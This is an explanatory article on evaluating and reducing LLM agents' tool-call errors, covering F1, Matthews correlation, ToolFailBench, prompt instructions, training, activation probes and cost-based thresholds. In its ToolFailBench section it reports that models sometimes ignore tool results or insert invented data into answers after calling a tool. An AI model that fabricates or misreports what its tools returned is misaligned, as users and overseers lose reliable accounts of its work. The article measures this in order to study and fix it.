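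Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that this is a general feature of F1. If a system can't tell which requests warrant a call and calls at random on a share *q* of them, its expected F1 is 2*qb* / (*q* + *b*), where *b* is the base rate. This rises with *q*, so the system does best by calling on every request, even if few of them warrant it. With Llama-3.1-8B's base rate, random calls on 19% of the problems would give an F1 of about 0.26, and calling on all of them would give 0.58, although the calls would be no better chosen. Lipton and colleagues consider this undesirable because the cases a system is looking for are usually rare in practice.

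These baselines also depend on how strictly the researchers define need. When Cheng and colleagues used five unaided attempts instead of ten, Llama-3.1-8B's base rate fell to 33.9%, and with fifteen it rose to 43.8%. The F1 for always calling would be 0.51 with five attempts and 0.61 with fifteen, with no change in the model's behavior.

Real models sometimes behave like these baselines. When Cheng and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B first state whether a tool was necessary, it answered no for all 817 TruthfulQA questions and made no searches. By the study's labels, 72% of its decisions were right, even though it missed all 228 of the searches it needed. In the ordinary run, where it made 220 searches, 69% of its decisions were right.

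### What the Matthews coefficient mends

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is a score that a system can't raise by always making the same choice. The biochemist B. W. Matthews introduced it in 1975. It measures how closely the system's calls track the need for them:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

A system scores 1 if it is always right and −1 if it is always wrong. If it calls at the same rate on requests that warrant a call and on those that don't, the two products in the numerator cancel and it scores 0. The formula gives zero divided by zero for a system that always calls or never calls. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, show why it makes sense to count this as 0 too.

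In an example from medicine, 91 of 100 people are sick. A program labels 99 of them sick, including all nine healthy people. Its accuracy is 0.90 and its F1 is 0.95, but its MCC is −0.03, as one would expect from a program that can't tell sick people from healthy ones.

For the two models in the arithmetic test, the calculation is:

- Qwen3-8B: (438 × 1,896 − 1,526 × 140) / √(1,964 × 578 × 3,422 × 2,036) ≈ 0.22
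- Llama-3.1-8B: (419 × 2,042 − 335 × 1,204) / √(754 × 1,623 × 2,377 × 3,246) ≈ 0.15

Both scores are low, but the coefficient does separate the models. Qwen called the calculator on 76% of the problems for which it needed it and 45% of the others, while Llama called it on 26% and 14%, respectively. Qwen made far too many calls, but its calls matched its needs somewhat better than Llama's did.

The coefficient is most useful for Llama-3.2-3B, which scores −0.07. This model called the calculator on 25% of the problems where it needed to and 31% of those where it didn't, which is slightly worse than calling at random. Its F1 of 0.33 is close to the other models' and doesn't show this.

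Which model ranks first also depends on the score. Of the four, Qwen3-4B ranks first by accuracy, Llama-3.1-8B by F1, and Qwen3-8B by MCC. Similarly, when Chicco and Jurman compared five methods for identifying colon cancer from gene activity, one method came first by MCC and another by both F1 and accuracy.

### What the coefficient still merges

Although the MCC uses all four counts, swapping the numbers of needless calls (FP) and missed calls (FN) in its formula leaves the result unchanged. A developer can therefore use it to see that a model decides poorly when to call tools, but not whether the model calls them too often or too rarely.

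A version of a model that misses fewer needed calls can also make more needless ones. In *When Top-K Misses the Decision*, Shen, Chen and Mao (2026) trained versions of Qwen3.5-9B to imitate two other models, one specialised in tool calls and the other in direct replies. One version had a recall of 91.5% and made needless calls on 14.2% of the requests it should have answered directly. Another, trained with an extra correction against calling, had a recall of 79.1% and made needless calls on 3.7%.

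On a test with equal numbers of the two kinds of request, these rates would give the two versions accuracies of 88.7% and 87.7% and the same MCC, 0.77. But the second version misses about two and a half times as many calls as the first and makes about a quarter as many needless ones. An airline whose agent has to look up every booking might prefer the first, and a company that pays for each search might prefer the second.

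The MCC also changes with the base rate, so comparing it across tests is risky. In *Mind your prevalence!*, Guesné, Hanser and colleagues (2024) describe an invented case in which a model has lower recall and specificity on one test set than on another but a higher MCC, because the two sets contain different shares of positive cases. In the arithmetic results, Qwen3-8B's recall and no-call accuracy would give it an MCC of 0.31 instead of 0.22 at Llama-3.1-8B's base rate, so the published counts understate its lead.

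A high score can also come from bad labels. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, showed in simulations that a classifier no better than a coin toss can get a relatively high MCC when the reference labels are imperfect. This requires the labels and the classifier to make some of the same mistakes. That is a risk in tests of tool use, where researchers often score one language model against labels produced by another. If both models wrongly treat a factual request as answerable without a search, the test will record the missed search as a correct no-call.

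### Separating the errors in ToolFailBench

Soni designed ToolFailBench to show where tool use goes wrong, instead of giving each model only a final score. The test, published in July 2026, has 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. Each field has 150 tasks that require a tool and 50 control tasks that a model should answer directly. The model can choose among nine tools.

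In the tasks that require a tool, the simulated tool returns a value that differs from what a model probably remembers. For example, a share-price tool might return $247.83 when the model's training data suggests about $180. If the model answers with the old price, it either made no call or ignored the result, and the record of its calls shows which. The control tasks are questions about general knowledge in the same field, such as the meaning of a financial term. The model still has the tools in these tasks but doesn't need them.

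Soni sorts failures into four main categories:

- **Tool-Skip:** the model makes no valid call on a task that requires one.
- **Result-Ignore:** it makes the call but doesn't use what the tool returned.
- **Output-Fabrication:** it makes the call but adds invented data to the answer.
- **Unnecessary-Tool-Use:** it calls a tool on a control task.

A fifth label covers control tasks that the model answers directly but wrongly. A set of fixed rules and two language models each label every response, and the majority label is used. The two language models outvoted the fixed rules in 8.4% of cases, often because the rules had rejected a correct answer that was worded differently.

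The main ranking orders 19 models by "clean tool-use rate", the share of tasks requiring a tool on which the model makes the call and reports the result faithfully. Grok-4.3 came first with 86.33%, though its lead over the next two models was small enough to be due to chance. The table shows seven of the 19 models.

| Model | Clean use | Missed calls | Result ignored | Data invented | Needless calls on control tasks | Control tasks correct |
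|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 97.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.3% | 19.9% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 79.1% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 0% | 97.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0% | 18.6% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.3% | 28.5% | 5.1% | 1.1% | 0% | 95.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 2.0% | 77.7% | 8.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% | 98.4% | 0% |

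Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4-Mini have almost the same clean-use rate but need different fixes. Nearly all of Qwen's failures are missed calls. GPT-5.4-Mini misses fewer calls, but on about one task in fifteen it makes the call and then ignores the result or adds something to it, which training it to call more often would not fix.

The clean-use rate leaves out the control tasks. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B have clean-use rates less than three points apart, with overlapping margins of error. Yet Qwen2.5-7B made no needless calls, while Llama-3.1-70B made them on more than three quarters of the control tasks. Size doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen2.5-72B is about as large as Llama-3.1-70B but answered 98.0% of the control tasks correctly, compared with 8.9% for Llama-3.1-70B.

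F1 would also have been a poor measure on this test, because three quarters of the tasks require a tool. A system that always called a tool would score about 0.86, while Qwen2.5-7B, which made no needless calls but missed 28.5% of the needed ones, would score about 0.83. With MCC, Qwen2.5-7B would score about 0.62 and the system that always calls would score 0.

The finance prompt included instructions to call a tool for any specific value and to answer questions about concepts without one. The near-zero rates of needless calls therefore partly reflect how well the models follow clear directions, and the rates might be higher in a product without such instructions. The Llama models made needless calls despite the instructions. Both judging models also had instructions to count a call to the wrong tool as a missed call, so the figures for missed calls may include some calls to the wrong tool.

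A model's rates can also change from one test to another. Llama-3.1-8B called a tool on nearly every control task here, but in the arithmetic test by Cheng and colleagues it made needless calls on only 14% of the problems it could solve reliably, and missed most of the calls it needed. The two tests used different tools, prompts and definitions of need.

### One number for the ranking, and what to print beside it

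Defenders of single scores reply that a ranking still needs one number. Chicco and Jurman recommend the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) for this, because a high value normally requires good results on both positive and negative cases. Foody calls the wish for a single value common but unrealistic, since no measure of accuracy is perfect.

ToolFailBench gives defenders of a single score some support. Apart from the two Llama models, which came last anyway, every model in the ranking answered at least 95% of the control tasks correctly, so including those tasks would have changed the order very little. Someone who used the ranking only to pick a strong model would not have been badly misled. The single score is much less useful to someone who has to repair a model or wants to use it on a different mix of requests.

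A report can serve both kinds of reader by printing recall, no-call accuracy, the call rate and the base rate of need beside the main score. Guesné and colleagues point out that recall, specificity (here, no-call accuracy), the base rate and the number of cases are enough to reconstruct the whole four-cell table. Qwen3-8B needed the calculator on 14.45% of 4,000 problems, or 578. Its recall of 75.8% means that it called the calculator on 438 of these and missed 140. Its no-call accuracy of 55.4% divides the other 3,422 problems into correct decisions not to call and needless calls. A reader can then work out precision or any other score, including one that counts a missed call as ten times worse than a needless one.

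The call rate can be calculated from those four figures, but it is worth reporting because an operator can measure it in a working product without labelling any requests. If a model called a tool on 20% of requests in testing and does so on 50% in use, either the requests or the model's behaviour must have changed. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* reports the total number of calls beside accuracy for easy, medium and hard tasks, so readers can see whether a method for reducing calls cut them mainly on easy tasks or at every level of difficulty.

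Readers also need the base rate, the share of requests that warrant a tool call, to judge whether a result will apply to their own users. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations for measuring AI in medical imaging, advises checking that a condition is as common in the study as in the population where doctors will use the system. The same check makes sense for tool calls, since precision and F1 usually fall when fewer requests warrant a call.

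*When Does an ASR Error Matter?* (2026), a study of voice agents that mishear their users, shows how to report a combined score along with its parts. Its main figure is the share of all requests on which the agent took the right action, either a correct call or no call. The paper also reports no-call accuracy, the share of required calls that named the right tool, and the share of those that also had the right arguments. It marks any ratio with a zero denominator as unavailable. For example, a system that never calls a tool has undefined precision, and reporting that as either 0% or 100% would be misleading.

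Authors also have to state what their rates count. *PluginEval* (Xu, Julius and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 3,000 requests in Chinese, of which 2,500 required a tool. Its version of recall counts a request as a success only if the model makes every required call with the right arguments. A model with a recall of 80% might therefore have missed calls in a fifth of the requests, or made every call but got some arguments, such as dates, wrong. The paper avoids this confusion by also reporting missed calls, wrong arguments and needless calls separately.

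Even a full set of rates can mislead if it combines tasks on which a model behaves differently. Pooling Qwen3-8B's results on arithmetic and factual questions gives a recall of 64%, but the model made 76% of the needed calculator calls and only 32% of the needed searches.

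## Whether one error can be reduced without increasing the other

Developers who try to stop an agent from making one error often get more of the other. Shen and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3.5-9B, and the one with an extra correction against calling tools made fewer needless calls but missed more needed ones. Other changes have greatly reduced one error while barely affecting the other. The result depends on whether a change makes a model less willing to call in general or better at recognising which requests need a call.

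### Moving the threshold and telling requests apart

An agent that decides whether to call a tool behaves as if it scored each request by how likely it is to warrant a call, and called the tool whenever the score passed a threshold. Suppose it receives eight requests. Four warrant a call, and their scores are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The other four don't, and their scores are 0.7, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The threshold determines how many needless calls the agent makes and how many warranted calls it misses.

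| Threshold | Recall | Needless-call rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2/4 = 50% | 0/4 = 0% |
| 0.55 | 3/4 = 75% | 1/4 = 25% |
| 0.35 | 4/4 = 100% | 2/4 = 50% |

The needless-call rate is 100% minus no-call accuracy. Lowering the threshold can only add calls, so neither recall nor the needless-call rate can fall. A graph of recall against the needless-call rate at every threshold is called a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve for an agent that calls at random is a diagonal line, because its recall always equals its needless-call rate. A better agent's curve bends towards the top left corner, where recall is 100% and the agent makes no needless calls.

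The area under this curve (AUROC) measures how well the scores separate the two kinds of request, regardless of the threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen request that warrants a call scores higher than a randomly chosen one that doesn't. The example has 4 × 4 = 16 such pairs. The request that warrants a call scores higher in 13 of them, so the AUROC is 13/16, or 0.81. Random scores would give 0.5, and perfect scores would give 1.0.

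Suppose that a better model gives the fifth request 0.3 instead of 0.7. The AUROC rises to 15/16, or 0.94. With a threshold of 0.55, the agent still makes three of the four warranted calls but no longer makes a needless one. With a threshold of 0.35, it makes all four warranted calls and one needless call instead of two. No threshold could have achieved this with the old scores.

Most studies publish only one recall and one no-call accuracy for each version of a model, which is a single point on its curve. If the scores for the two kinds of request follow bell curves of equal width, one point is enough to estimate the whole area:

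AUROC ≈ Φ([*z*(recall) + *z*(no-call accuracy)] / √2)

Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*, and *z* is the inverse of Φ. For the two versions that Shen and colleagues trained, the formula gives 0.96 and 0.97. They separate requests about equally well, so the correction seems to have mainly raised the threshold. Real scores may not follow bell curves, and small differences between such estimates mean little.

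### What an instruction in the prompt does

The simplest way to change how readily a model calls tools is to add an instruction to the prompt. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried this in a paper whose title, like that of the separate study by Wu and colleagues, begins *To Call or Not to Call*. They used the When2Call questions that warrant either a tool call or a follow-up question. When a follow-up question was warranted, they counted a direct answer or a refusal as an error, so their no-call accuracy is a little stricter than the usual measure. They added one sentence to each request: "When the user's request lacks necessary details, ask before taking action."

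| Model | Recall: before → after | No-call accuracy: before → after | Overall accuracy: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96% → 68% | 38% → 77% | 69.8% → 72.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96% → 68% | 38% → 79% | 69.9% → 73.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 99% → 95% | 2% → 16% | 55.2% → 59.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 99% → 58% | 6% → 59% | 57.1% → 58.7% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 92% → 62% | 35% → 72% | 66.0% → 66.1% |
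| Ministral-3-8B | 92% → 36% | 42% → 87% | 69.3% → 59.0% |

Recall fell in all six models, yet overall accuracy rose in five. A developer who watched only overall accuracy would have kept the sentence for Qwen3.5-4B, even though its missed calls rose from 4% to 32% of the requests that warranted one. Its accuracy rose because it had been making so many needless calls that calling less often fixed more errors than it caused. The sentence made Qwen3.5-4B and Ministral-3-8B less likely to call but no better at detecting when a detail was missing. Their estimated AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.81 and from 0.80 to 0.71, respectively.

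The same sentence worked much better for one model on another test. Shi and colleagues also tested it on 100 requests from ACEBench, half of which warranted a call. With the added sentence, Qwen3.5-9B lost 4 of its 50 correct calls and asked for the missing detail in 25 more of the other 50 requests. Ministral-3-8B lost 28 correct calls and gained 12 correct questions. An instruction can therefore do more than move a threshold, perhaps because it also conveys what the test's designers expect. But a developer can't predict how the gains will compare with the losses without measuring both errors on the model in question.

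*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* tests instructions more systematically, on the When2Tool benchmark. Its 18 simulated environments cover three reasons for needing a tool: the calculation is too large, the model doesn't know the fact, or the procedure has too many steps to follow reliably. Each environment has easy, medium and hard tasks. In the environment for looking up years, an easy task is to find the year of the first crewed Moon landing, a medium one is to find the year of the Treaty of Tordesillas, and a hard one is to find the year of an invented treaty that no model could have read about.

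With no instruction about when to use tools, the six Qwen3 and Llama models in the study made between 2,100 and 4,400 calls on 2,250 tasks. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on the 750 easy tasks. The paper treats this as overuse, and much of it must be, but "easy" doesn't mean that every model could do the task alone. Without tools, the six models solved an average of 69% of the easy tasks. Qwen3-1.7B solved only 37%, so many of its calls on easy tasks were probably needed.

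The researchers next told the models that tools were expensive and that they should use them sparingly. They then divided the change in accuracy by the number of calls saved per task. By this measure, Qwen3-4B would lose 17 percentage points of accuracy on easy tasks and 42 points on hard ones if it made an average of one fewer call per task. The instruction removed needed calls along with needless ones, and losing a call lowers accuracy more on hard tasks because the model can seldom solve them without the tool.

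Asking the models to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting had mixed results. For Qwen3-14B, the number of points lost per saved call fell from 15 to 7 on easy tasks, but only to 35 on hard ones. The two Llama models described the calls they intended to make but almost never made a valid one. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy dropped from 79.5% to 31.2%. These were strictly missed calls, but they came from formatting failures, not from judging that no tool was necessary.

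### Training a model to hold back

Training can change the scores themselves, so in principle it can reduce both errors. Early attempts often reduced one error but increased the other. In *Hammer*, Lin, Wen and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned small models, intended for phones, on 60,000 examples of tool calls. As the models got better at making calls, they got worse at recognising when none of the available tools suited the request. To counter this, the researchers added 7,500 examples in which the right response was to call no tool.

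The 7-billion-parameter model from Lin and colleagues scored 73% on the Berkeley leaderboard's irrelevance category, where the model should not make a call, and 93% on its relevance category, where it should. An earlier model of the same size, xLAM-7B, scored 80% on both. The newer model therefore called more readily and had a better overall score, but it also made more needless calls. The relevance figures are weak evidence, because the published percentages are consistent with a category of only 41 questions. If so, the two models differ by five answers.

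Ross and colleagues compared two ways of teaching models when not to call a tool, using training questions built in the same way as those in When2Call. Fine-tuning trains a model to produce the right response to each question. Preference training shows it a right and a wrong response to the same question and trains it to favour the right one. The researchers applied both methods to two Mistral-NeMo-Minitron models that would otherwise have been trained only on ordinary tool-calling data, then tested the results on the Berkeley leaderboard.

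| Model and training | Correct calls | No-call accuracy when no tool fits |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, ordinary tool-calling data | 57.9% | 41.1% |
| 4B, fine-tuning with When2Call data | 51.7% | 67.5% |
| 4B, preference training | 54.0% | 77.4% |
| 8B, ordinary tool-calling data | 62.2% | 36.3% |
| 8B, fine-tuning with When2Call data | 57.5% | 61.0% |
| 8B, preference training | 62.5% | 78.1% |

Fine-tuning made both models more cautious but lowered their call accuracy. Preference training did better on both measures at both sizes. The smaller model still lost 3.9 points of call accuracy, but the larger one gained 42 points of no-call accuracy, more than doubling it, and lost no call accuracy. A change of threshold alone probably wouldn't produce that result, since such a large gain in no-call accuracy should make the model miss some calls.

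The preference data also gave some protection against losing correct calls, since half of it paired a correct response with one that lacked a required argument, had a wrong value or left out one of several calls. Because the leaderboard also checks arguments, the larger model might have missed a few more calls but made up for them by filling in the arguments of others more accurately. Separate figures for missed calls would show whether it did. Training on the ordinary data had also left the model with a no-call accuracy of only 36%, so it had a lot of room to improve.

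Adding training examples in which the model should not call a tool is not enough by itself to reduce one error without increasing the other. Ross and colleagues paired ordinary instructions with random, unrelated tools so that the smaller model would see many such examples. It improved on When2Call but became too reluctant to call a tool that did fit. These examples are easy to distinguish from requests that need a tool, so they may teach a model to call less often without teaching it much about harder decisions. When2Call's own questions are harder because the available tools are related to the request.

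Training a model on correct decisions can also fail to change its decisions. The When2Tool researchers trained Qwen3-4B on 900 tasks, using a direct answer as the target if the model had solved the task without tools and a tool call if it hadn't. Accuracy rose from 89.2% to 91.3%, but the model still made about 0.95 calls per task. With 6,000 examples, that rose to 1.00. The training apparently improved the model's answers more than its decisions about when to call a tool.

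### Reading the need for a tool from inside the model

As a language model processes a request, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers called activations. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* uses a probe, a small classifier trained to predict from these activations whether the model will fail without a tool. The probe multiplies each activation at the last word of the request by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The researchers set the weights using 900 tasks on which they already knew whether the model could succeed alone.

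On 2,250 new tasks, the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.89 for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, to 0.96 for Qwen3-14B. Given a task that Qwen3-14B can't do alone and one that it can, the probe gives the first a higher score 96% of the time. Within each level of difficulty, the AUROC was still between 0.83 and 0.96, so the probes had learned more than the difference between the easy and hard sets.

The paper's title says that the models "already know" when to call, which is a strong reading of this result. The activations hold information that predicts failure, but part of it may be surface clues, such as the length of the numbers in a sum. The researchers accept that they haven't ruled this out. They trained a second probe only to tell easy tasks from hard ones. When each probe steered Qwen3-4B to about 0.46 calls per task, the model scored 82.2% with this cruder probe and 84.8% with the original.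 The source of the signal may not matter to an operator who only wants better decisions, provided the signal also works on new kinds of request.

Their method for using the signal is Probe&Prefill. The model reads the request, the probe estimates the probability that the model needs a tool, and the software then writes the opening sentence of the model's reply. If the probability is below a chosen threshold, the sentence states that the model can solve the problem directly; otherwise, it states that the model needs a tool. The model then continues the reply and can still do the opposite of what that sentence states. The probe adds less than a thousandth of a second.

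The table compares Probe&Prefill, at a threshold of 0.5, with the instruction to use tools sparingly. Each figure is the average change from default behaviour across all six models.

| Method | Easy tasks: calls per task | Easy tasks: accuracy | Hard tasks: calls per task | Hard tasks: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to use tools sparingly | −0.55 | −6.3 points | −0.35 | −11.1 points |
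| Probe&Prefill | −0.66 | −1.1 points | −0.24 | −0.8 points |

The probe saved more calls on easy tasks than on hard ones, as one would expect if it were better at telling needed calls from needless ones. At a lower threshold of 0.3, four of the six models were more accurate than by default and made fewer calls. Qwen3-14B's accuracy, for example, rose from 93.7% to 94.1% while its calls fell from 2,211 to 1,509, and Qwen3-4B's rose from 89.2% to 90.4% while its calls fell from 2,118 to 1,707. These figures don't count missed and needless calls separately, but a model that had only become more reluctant to call tools would probably have lost accuracy.

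The two Llama models had very different results, which the averages don't show. Llama-3.1-8B often ignored the opening sentence and lost 9.8 points of accuracy at a threshold of 0.5. Llama-3.3-70B gained 5.2 points and made a third fewer calls, but it did almost equally well at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, and its calls barely changed, so the probe's output can't have made much difference. Simply having an opening sentence seems to have helped.

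A fairer test of the signal keeps the number of calls the same and changes only what decides where they are made. With Qwen3-4B making about 0.76 calls per task, the probe gave an accuracy of 90.4%. Using the model's probability of answering "no" when asked whether it could solve the task alone gave 87.1%, and using the probability that it would begin its reply with a tool call gave 85.6%. The probe ranked the tasks better than either of the model's own probabilities did.

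Li and colleagues made a similar comparison a year earlier with yes-or-no questions about whether a request needs a tool. Llama-3-8B's first answer matched the label 58.3% of the time. Choosing the best threshold for its probability of answering "yes" raised accuracy only to 62.7%, while a probe with its own thresholds reached 74.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the probe's better signal. With a fuller prompt, the probe's advantage over the adjusted threshold shrank to 1.5 points. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on 4,000 examples, all three methods scored about the same, between 80.8% and 82.3%.

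### The gap between recognising a need and acting on it

It is odd that the model makes so little use of the signal in its activations if that signal is so useful. To find out why, Cheng and colleagues trained two probes on each of their four small models. One predicted whether the model needed a tool, as judged by their strict test of repeated unaided attempts, and the other predicted whether it would call one. Both worked well on arithmetic. When they traced each error through these two stages, they found that in most cases the first probe's prediction was correct but the model did the opposite. In many of these cases its prediction was almost certain, so doubt about the need doesn't explain the errors.

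A probe's weights define a direction in the space of the model's activations. In the last layer, just before the model starts its reply, the direction for needing a tool and the direction for calling one were nearly at right angles. Cheng and colleagues take this to mean that the information about need has little influence on the call. The angle alone is weak evidence for this, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular. The traced errors are better evidence. But a probe can find information that the model doesn't use, and the researchers acknowledge that their evidence about need is correlational.

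The researchers also tested a remedy in which software forced the model to begin a tool call when the probe predicted a need and blocked the call when it predicted none. The table shows the share of all decisions that didn't match the model's need, on questions not used to train the probe. The last column shows the share that a model would get wrong if it never called a tool.

| Model and task | Before | With the probe in control | Never calling |
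|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6% | 9.4% | 14.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 37.8% | 14.8% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, factual questions | 30.5% | 19.9% | 26.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual questions | 28.7% | 15.9% | 27.9% |

All four results beat the policy of never calling, so the probe must have been distinguishing requests that needed a tool from those that didn't. But Cheng and colleagues publish only the total of the two errors, so even a large drop doesn't show that both fell. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B originally missed calls on 3.5% of problems and made needless ones on 38.2%. The new total is 9.4%, and if most of that is missed calls, they increased. Llama-3.1-8B started with 30.1% missed calls and 8.4% needless ones on arithmetic. Its new total is 14.8%, so missed calls must have fallen by at least half, but needless calls could have risen.

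The study also doesn't report whether the answers improved. Forcing a needed call helps only if the model can use the result, and Llama3.2-3B's failures with a calculator show that some models can't.

### Correcting a general lean towards calling

Shi and colleagues offer a different diagnosis, in which the model has a constant lean towards calling on top of whatever it has recognised in the request. They used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that re-express a model's activations as a limited number of active features. Some features were more active just before the model called a tool, and others just before it asked the user for a detail. The researchers averaged each group and subtracted the second from the first to get a margin, *m*. They then fitted this equation to the model's decisions:

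probability of a call = 1 / (1 + e^−(β*m* + β₀))

The slope β measures how strongly the margin affects the decision, and β₀ is a constant lean toward or away from calling a tool. If β₀ were zero, a margin of zero would give a 50% probability of calling. For Qwen3.5-4B, β was about 4.0 and β₀ about 2.1, so the model called 89% of the time when the two groups of features were equally active. Calling and not calling were equally likely at a margin of −β₀/β, or −0.53. Across the study's six main models, the probability of calling at a margin of zero ranged from 84% to over 99%.

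The zero point depends on which features the researchers choose. Gemma-3-4B's probability fell from 86% to 25% when they used five features on each side instead of 25. But the lean appeared in 34 of 36 settings when they retrained the autoencoders, so it is unlikely to be an accident of measurement. They also found it in a version of Qwen3.5-4B that hadn't yet been trained to follow instructions, so the later training didn't create it. That training slightly reduced the model's needless calls.

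To correct it, the researchers shifted the activations to move every margin by −β₀/β. This amount comes from the fitted equation, so it didn't need tuning. Qwen3.5-9B's no-call accuracy rose by 17 points and its recall fell by 5. The changes were 13 and 4 points for Qwen3.5-4B, and 11 and 5 for Ministral-3-3B. This is a much better trade-off than the added sentence gave. The paper describes the effect on valid calls as minimal, though Qwen3.5-4B missed 8.2% of the calls it should have made, up from 4.0%.

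The correction shifts every request by the same amount, so it is by design a change of threshold. It seems to sacrifice little recall because these models start out calling a tool on almost every request that warrants one. This puts them near the flat top of the curve, where a small loss of recall removes many needless calls. Further along the curve, removing as many needless calls would lose more recall. For the five models other than Gemma-3-1B, 97% of the warranted calls that the correction removed had margins in the lower half, close to the dividing line.

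Changing the threshold cannot reduce one error without increasing the other when a model's scores don't separate warranted calls from needless ones. The Gemma models' features barely distinguished the two. The correction left Gemma-3-4B almost unchanged, with no-call accuracy below 6%. In Gemma-3-1B, it raised no-call accuracy by 7 points but lowered recall by 9, and overall accuracy fell. In another run with a weaker version of the correction, Gemma-3-1B lost 24% of its warranted calls, including some with the highest margins.

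The separation did improve when Qwen3.5-4B wrote out its reasoning before replying. Shi and colleagues compared the model with this feature off and on. The last column of the table gives the AUROC estimated from the single-point formula.

| Qwen3.5-4B | Recall | No-call accuracy | Estimated AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 96.0% | 37.8% | 0.85 |
| With the added sentence | 68.1% | 77.3% | 0.81 |
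| With the lean corrected | 91.8% | 51.1% | 0.84 |
| Second run, reasoning off | 96.4% | 36.3% | 0.85 |
| Second run, reasoning on | 95.5% | 59.3% | 0.91 |

Reasoning raised no-call accuracy by 23 points and lowered recall by less than one point. The average margin stayed at about 0.73 on requests that warranted a call but fell from −0.17 to −0.58 on requests with a missing detail, which widened the gap between the two groups. The lean towards calling remained, so a developer might gain more by correcting it as well, although the researchers didn't test reasoning and this correction together.

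This result seems to conflict with the When2Tool experiments, in which reasoning before acting made models miss calls they needed, but the tasks were different. A model can find a missing detail by comparing the request with the tool's list of required arguments, both of which it can see. Reasoning is less helpful for judging whether it will get a long calculation right. Qwen3.5-4B's reasoning was also built in, while When2Tool asked for reasoning in the prompt, which two of the models it tested couldn't combine with a valid call.

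### Where the signal is weak

The probes did best on arithmetic and similar tasks, where the difficulty is visible in the request. A sum with twelve-digit numbers looks harder than one with two-digit numbers, but a question about an obscure film director looks much like a question about a famous one. Cheng and colleagues found this gap between the two kinds of task in all four of their models and again in Llama-3.1-70B. In the larger model, the probe for need reached a Matthews coefficient of at least 0.4 at 86% of the tested positions for arithmetic, compared with 40% for factual questions.

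When2Tool also tested Qwen3-4B on six collections of factual questions with a search engine. Even after training on questions from each collection, the probe's AUROC was between 0.64 and 0.84. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine two facts, steering the model with the probe halved the searches from 802 to 404 and raised accuracy from 26.0% to 28.8%. On Natural Questions, it removed only 6% of the searches, and accuracy fell by 2.8 points. The researchers picked the best threshold for each collection after seeing the results, which makes the method look better than it would with thresholds chosen in advance.

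The HotpotQA savings aren't all due to the probe recognising needless searches, either. Telling the model that it had to use the tool also cut the searches, to 367, with no loss of accuracy. That instruction is unlikely to have helped the model recognise when not to search, so by default it probably searched several times for the same question. Both methods may have reduced that repetition.

Most of these experiments used open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and the largest had 70 billion. These probes and corrections need access to a model's activations, so the companies that run closed models such as GPT-5.5 or Grok-4.3 could apply them, but outside researchers can only test how those models behave. In Soni's test, Grok-4.3 missed half as many calls as Llama-3.1-70B and made almost no needless ones, so a better model can make fewer errors of both kinds. But the models in that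 test were told which questions called for a tool, so the results don't show how well Grok-4.3 would judge an unfamiliar request without such a rule.

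## How the cost of each error sets the threshold for calling

Even good probes score some requests that warrant a call lower than some that don't, so a developer still has to choose a threshold. The right threshold depends on how much harm a needless call and a missed call would each do, which is very different for a web search and a bank transfer.

### Deriving the threshold

Let *n* be the cost of a needless call, *m* the cost of a missed call, and *p* the probability that a request warrants a call. The costs can be in dollars, minutes or anything else, as long as both use the same unit. If the agent calls, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*n*. If it doesn't call, its expected cost is *pm*. Calling is therefore cheaper when (1 − *p*)*n* is less than *pm*, which rearranges to:

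*p* > *n* / (*n* + *m*)

Suppose a needless web search costs 1 unit, for the fee and a few seconds' delay, and a missed one costs 20, because the user may act on a false answer. The threshold is 1/21, or about 5%, so the agent should search even if there is only a 10% chance that it needs to. Now suppose the tool makes an irreversible payment. A needless payment costs 50, while a missed one costs only 5, because the user can ask again. The threshold is 50/55, or about 91%.

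| Probability that a call is warranted | Search: cost of calling | Search: cost of not calling | Payment: cost of calling | Payment: cost of not calling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.97 | 0.60 | 48.50 | 0.15 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 4.00 | 40.00 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 16.00 | 10.00 | 4.00 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 19.00 | 2.50 | 4.75 |

An agent that can both search and make payments needs a separate threshold for each tool. If it used 50% for both, it would skip a search that had a 20% chance of being needed and make a payment that had a 20% chance of being wrong. Both choices have worse results on average than the alternative. Even one threshold per tool is a simplification, since a mistaken refund of $5,000 does more harm than one of $5.

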